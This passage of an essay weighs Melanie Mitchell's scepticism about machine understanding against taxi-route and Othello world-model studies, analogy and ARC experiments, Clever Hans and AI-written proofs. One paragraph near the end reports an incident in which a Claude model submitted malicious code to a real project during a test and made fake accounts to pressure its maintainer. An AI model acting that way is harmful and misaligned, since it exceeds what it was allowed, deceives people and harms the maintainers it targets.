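Vafa and colleagues found a much less orderly world model in a similar experiment. They turned records of New York taxi rides into sequences of directions across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

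By the usual measures, all three networks did very well. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a probe correctly identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

The researchers then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place. If two routes reach one intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. On a scale where a true map scores 100%, the network trained on shortest routes scored 10%, the one trained on varied routes 5% and the one trained on random wandering 50%. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the best network's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with random mistakes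 added at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes could not explain the result.

The faults mattered when a trip went off course. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of trips that were still valid at each rate of replacement.

| Training routes | Never | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
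|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A driver with a map would find another way. The first two networks seem to have learned good routes without learning how the streets connect.

Othello shows the same divide. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two networks from Li and colleagues' study. The one trained on random games passed, and the one trained on championship games failed. The variety of the training data seems to matter more than its quantity, because random play and random wandering lead into situations that purposeful experts avoid. The network trained on random games did have more data, with 20 million games compared with about 140,000. But in the taxi experiment, the network trained on varied routes had more than ten times as many examples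 as the one trained on shortest routes, and it coped with detours no better.

This gives a better version of Mitchell's second premise. Human writing is purposeful too, and people seldom describe the dull or pointless events that would expose a faulty picture of the world. A model can therefore predict most text without getting the obvious facts quite right, which is a greater danger than those facts being missing from text. It is uncertain how serious this danger is for large models, because their training text is far more varied than taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models on logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved every fully specified puzzle but often treated the same situation differently when different clues led to it.

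Chen and colleagues treat the Othello result as evidence of model-based understanding and the taxi result as evidence against it, but only within the small world each result covers. They ask how accurate and coherent a world model must be, and whether it must connect with wider knowledge, before it counts as deep understanding. Human mental maps also contain errors, so a single inconsistency does not rule out understanding, but failing after one wrong turn in a hundred is a better reason to doubt it.

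### Core knowledge and "infant metaphysics"

Mitchell's last two premises come from developmental psychology. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, the best-known defender of core knowledge, holds that babies do not have to learn from scratch that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden and cannot pass through one another, or that agents pursue goals. Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look. Babies a few months old tend to look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another than when it stops, as if they had expected it to stop.

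Critics reply that such babies have already spent months watching objects and may look longer at a display for other reasons, such as novelty. Mitchell and Krakauer note that researchers still disagree about how far human concepts are innate or learned by general means. In the column, Mitchell mentions only the view that favours her proposal.

Even if Spelke is right about babies, engineers may not need to build the same knowledge into machines, because a machine may be able to learn what evolution gave infants. The Othello network began with random connections and no knowledge of the board's geometry. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta reported a result closer to how infants learn. Their model, V-JEPA, had no built-in rules about objects and learned by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. When they showed it pairs of clips, its predictions were usually less accurate for the physically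 impossible clip, such as one in which an object vanished behind a screen.

LeCun's V-JEPA learned from video, and its result suggests that sensory data may supply what Mitchell wanted to build in. This counts against her remedy but doesn't support learning from text. Language models that could also take in video did little better than chance on the same kind of test, although those models are now old.

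Innate knowledge could still explain why people need so much less data. Agüera y Arcas allowed for this in 2021, and Sutskever made a more specific case in 2025. He thinks evolution probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Language, mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he suspects people are also better learners. His view is compatible with core knowledge of objects and space, but it implies that building such knowledge into machines would close only part of the gap. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) favours combining language with probabilistic programs and statistical models of human thought.

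Mitchell's proposal for testing is sound whether or not developers build core knowledge into models. A model that can write a physics essay may still misjudge where things are. Misread images caused most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the 2026 set of questions that people find easy. Vafa and colleagues test whether a model recognizes when two routes lead to the same place. Their test is also close to "infant metaphysics", because the principle is too basic to be tested in exams for adults.

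### Models that learn from more than text

Mitchell's thesis concerns machines exposed only to language, and the leading models are no longer trained that way. NVIDIA's report noted in March 2023 that GPT-4 could read images as well as text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error on tasks. As Sutskever describes it, a model attempts a problem, perhaps through thousands of steps, and a score for the final answer is then used to adjust all the steps that led to it. He said in 2025 that, judging by what people wrote online, companies were using more computing power for this than for the original training to predict text.

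These methods weaken Mitchell's objection in different ways. Pictures give a model information about shapes and positions that writers leave out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system with both pictures and words plausibly understands strawberries more deeply than one with words alone, because strawberries have more ways to influence it. Trial and error adds the consequences of a model's own actions. A model that writes a program and learns whether it worked gets a correction that doesn't come from an author's description. It may also end up in awkward situations that good examples avoid, an experience the taxi networks trained on shortest routes lacked. But most such tasks take place inside a computer, and a model learns little about bottles or mail trucks from writing a program that passes its tests.

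Results from today's leading models therefore can neither refute nor confirm the claim about text-only machines. A fair test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one on text alone and one on text, images and action, and compare them on basic physical questions that neither was trained on. If the text-only model represented unfamiliar scenes consistently, Mitchell's third premise would be false. If it kept failing as its training text grew while the other model improved, her premise would gain support, though one design's failure could not prove that every text-only machine must fail.

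## Mitchell's scepticism before and after the essay

When Mitchell wrote the column, she had doubted for years that machines understand language. She has since tested her claim about scores in a series of experiments and gradually softened her claim about text.

### Before the essay

In October 2018 Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song brought thirty researchers to the Santa Fe Institute to discuss what understanding is and whether machines could have it. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), her summary of the meeting, Mitchell lists abilities that accompany understanding in people and animals, such as analogy, causal models of the world and knowledge of one's own thinking, but does not define it. One participant proposed testing whether a machine has the concept of jumping by checking that it can jump when told to, point out someone else who is jumping, act out a jump with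 two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling. Mitchell also casts doubt on the Winograd scores, and another participant warned that "in any set challenge there are likely to be cheap tricks".

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell blames the field's overconfident forecasts on four fallacies:

- Researchers treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- They expect machines to find easy what people find easy, although computers beat chess champions long before they could match a toddler's common sense.
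- They describe programs and tests with words for human abilities, such as "read" and "understand", and then take the words literally.
- They assume that intelligence resides entirely in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

A year after the essay, Mitchell applied the same doubts to AI safety in another Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). Some safety researchers hope that machines can learn people's values by observing what people do. Mitchell objected that a notion such as kindness depends heavily on context, so a machine would need humanlike concepts before it could learn it. She also doubted that a machine could far exceed human intelligence and still pursue a foolish goal it was given, because intelligence and goals are closely connected in people. But evidence about people doesn't rule out a machine that works differently.

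### Analogies in altered alphabets

Mitchell has studied analogy since the 1980s, when she worked with Hofstadter on puzzles made of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether GPT models could still solve them in an unfamiliar alphabet.

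They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. In an alphabet that begins a u c d e, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models did much worse in the altered ones. Scores were low on harder puzzles. When a puzzle combined three complications, such as reversed order and distracting extra letters, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%.

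In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that problems with altered alphabets test counting ability. They argued that a solver must work out each letter's position in the list, and that language models count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell responded that a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 had answered that simpler question correctly every time.

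The experiment with code doesn't show how much the counting helped, because Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, and that reasoning may have helped more than the counting. In either case, GPT-4 could solve such puzzles under better conditions, so its low score didn't prove that it lacked the ability.

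Counting is less likely to explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave GPT-4 and human volunteers three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the missing entry was in the bottom right corner, but only 47.7% when its position was random. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%, respectively. A program trained to continue text may simply be better at supplying the last item than one in the middle.

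These models are now old, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test any that reason before they answer. But language models still have difficulty with distant analogies. *ARCANA* (2026) presents puzzles that link real objects or physical events to patterns on a grid. People solve them reliably and language models do worse, although models solved several more when a new method made them reflect on their answers.

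### Right answers and unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test reasoning with core knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% in 2024, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough.

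Mitchell's group wanted to know whether such models had found the puzzles' intended rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, an easier set of 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the new grid and the rule behind it, first with digits standing for the colours and then with images. The table gives percentages.

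| Model | Digits: right grid | Digits: intended rule, among right grids | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 got with digits. But when people were right, they gave the intended rule 91.1% of the time. In one task the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples, but the digits were arbitrary labels.

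The gap between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest. The 91.1% leaves out the rules that the researchers could not classify, which were almost 19% of the rules people gave with right answers. If all of them missed the intended idea, the human figure would be 74.0%, about the same as o3's. People also had no digits to exploit, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the version with digits. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, a model's rule received the same classification each time in just over half of cases.

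With images, by contrast, accuracy understated what the models could do. All three found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they misjudged the grid's size or put objects in slightly the wrong place. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers readily discount a language model's good scores but seldom its bad ones, though Mitchell's group discounted both.

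Mitchell lists this study as one of her two papers for the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The other, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original ARC puzzles. As in the jumping test from 2018, a model had to use the same idea in several ways. It had to write a puzzle's rule as a program, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid.

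The models solved 63% to 89% of the standard puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Much of this drop arises because a model has more chances to fail when it must pass every test, as with twin scoring. All five models passed every test more often than their separate scores would predict if their errors were independent.

The researchers therefore also compared giving GPT-5.4 five different tests with giving it one test five times. On 20 puzzles where it had previously passed every test, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tests and 20.2% with a repeated test. When the task of inventing examples was excluded, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 was unreliable, but only weak evidence that it could use a rule in one way and not in another.

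Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The figure confirms that models sometimes break rules they have stated correctly, but it doesn't show how often.

The models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new puzzles. The team kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the standard way, but did not measure how many people would pass all five tests. Without that comparison, the low scores are weak evidence of how far the models fall short of people.

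### Clever Hans and the six principles

Mitchell gave a keynote at NeurIPS 2025 on how to test machines. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, borrows its methods from research on babies and animals. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 an official investigation declared his abilities genuine.

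The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces the horse could not see. Hans failed both tests. He had been watching for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping, and Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

Mitchell uses Hans to explain the second of her six principles, but his story helps to explain them all:

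1. Beware of seeing human traits in other things. Spectators thought Hans was calculating because a person who gave those answers would have been.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design experiments that could support a different explanation, as Pfungst did.
3. Vary the test. The choice of variation matters, because Hans passed without his trainer as long as the new questioner knew the answer.
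4. Find out how the subject does it. Correct taps could come from arithmetic or from reading faces.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Hans performed well without knowing arithmetic, while a baby may know that a hidden toy still exists but be unable to plan a search for it.
6. Study failures and publish negative results. The horse's mistakes revealed his real talent, which was reading people.

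Psychologists are just as sceptical of claims about babies. In 2007 a team reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it down. Another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top in the helpful scene, and in 2012 it found that babies seemed to prefer whichever scene had the bouncing. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helpful puppet. Mitchell would like AI researchers to challenge and repeat each other's work like this, but she says conferences tend to dismiss such studies as "incremental".

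### Jagged intelligence and hype

Mitchell gave her fullest account of AI hype in "Jagged Intelligence," an essay published in *The Yale Review* in June 2026. The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI systems. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but an AI system may solve a hard problem and fail an easy one that resembles it.

Her example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this.

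The Apple study first appeared in October 2024, so it can't show that the leading models of late 2026 still make this mistake, and Mitchell cites no newer test of it. The evidence that models are still inconsistent in general is better. GPT-5.4 had passed 20 ARC puzzles in all five ways, but for 15 of them it then failed at least one of ten new versions. *Humanity's First Exam* provides further evidence, though mainly about reading images.

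Mitchell also argues that benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will affect jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She thinks the forecast failed because a job is more than a list of separate tasks, since a worker must see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. One failed forecast doesn't prove that the next will fail. Her argument also applies better to tests of isolated tasks than to tests in which a system has to complete a whole project.

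Mitchell's third complaint is about metaphors. People tend to think of a chatbot as an individual mind, while some scholars compare it to a library or a printing press, which gives people access to what others have written. The choice of metaphor affects arguments about copyright. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument that would make little sense for a library. But the library metaphor also has a weakness, because a library doesn't write programs or send messages.

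In a March 2026 interview with the writer Benjamin Riley, Mitchell made a related objection to prominent people calling AI systems sentient, devious or scheming, and said that politicians were making policy on that basis (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Mitchell can reasonably object that such words suggest a humanlike mind, but plainer words would describe the same conduct, and the maintainer would need the same protection from it.

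### From "cannot" to "not like ours"

In 2021 Mitchell wrote that machines exposed only to language "cannot gain" an understanding of the world. In *Jagged Intelligence* she accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. She no longer rules out that a language model could have an internal model of the world, but says that any such models "are not like ours".

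The new claim is much weaker, and her own experiments support it better. A model that sorts shapes by arbitrary digits seems to represent a puzzle differently from how most people do. But a different representation can still be accurate, so this difference alone doesn't show that a machine fails to understand.

Her reasons have changed as well. In the 2021 column she recommended building into AI systems the core knowledge that infants supposedly have, but in the NeurIPS lecture she says it is controversial whether people are born with that knowledge. In 2026 she puts more weight on how people learn, by exploring the world and caring about the consequences of what they do.

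She is less settled on whether intelligence requires a body. She told Riley that she was "agnostic" on the question, though she thought that a body makes learning more efficient. Less than three months later, *Jagged Intelligence* gave our bodies as one reason why training on language alone will not suffice. The two statements are compatible if she means that a machine without a body can be intelligent, but not in a human way. Even then, people and machines might end up knowing the same things despite learning differently.

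### The proof of VP ≠ VNP

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test of Mitchell's scepticism than any benchmark. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently. The proofs establish that they can't do the same for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

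Mitchell often attributes high scores to memorisation, or to "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training text. The models could draw on decades of related mathematics, as a human mathematician would, but they could not have retrieved a proof that nobody had written. Shortcuts are an equally poor explanation, because both proofs come in versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, and so can't be right by luck the way a grid can.

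This weakens several of her claims. In *Jagged Intelligence* she writes that AI systems struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. That is too broad if it covers research mathematics. She also told Riley that language models did not yet have the world models and analogies needed to deal with novelty, but AI systems now deal with it very well, at least in mathematics. In her NeurIPS lecture she quotes a warning that success on Olympiad problems doesn't prove expert-level mathematical reasoning. The warning was sound, but new theorems are much stronger evidence of such reasoning than Olympiad scores.

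Other claims of Mitchell's still hold. A system that proves a famous theorem but misreads a simple picture is jagged in her sense. Proving a theorem also doesn't require a system to be right nearly every time, as medical translation does, because one successful attempt is enough. And her 2021 argument depended on unstated facts about bottles and mail trucks, which a theorem about permanents doesn't involve.

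In August 2026, before these proofs appeared, Mitchell discussed AI-assisted mathematics in a Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). According to the introduction, she thinks AI works through nonhuman mechanisms. The proofs don't contradict that, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it.

### Do sceptics keep moving the standard?

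Critics often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, and Mitchell's record gives this accusation some support. When models matched people on Winograd schemas, she pointed to shortcuts. When o3 matched people on ConceptARC grids, her group looked at the rules behind its answers. When newer models did well on ARC, the group asked for five uses of each rule.

Her closest reply is in the NeurIPS lecture. She says that people dismiss researchers like her as "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and tell them that negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. In her view, these critics are using speculation about the future to reject facts about the present. She adds that the field needs more rigorous methods rather than harder benchmarks.

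That is a good defence of looking for shortcuts. Pfungst was also right to demand more evidence after Hans had passed an official test. A further defence of the ConceptARC study is that the researchers took the human rules from a study published in 2023, before any of the three models existed.

*PotARCin* is more open to the charge. A new standard is fair if people can meet it, and nobody knows how many people would pass all five tests on the new puzzles. Beger and colleagues leave a formal study of people to future work. If they also said in advance what score would count as understanding the rules, Mitchell would have a clear reason to change her mind if a model reached it.
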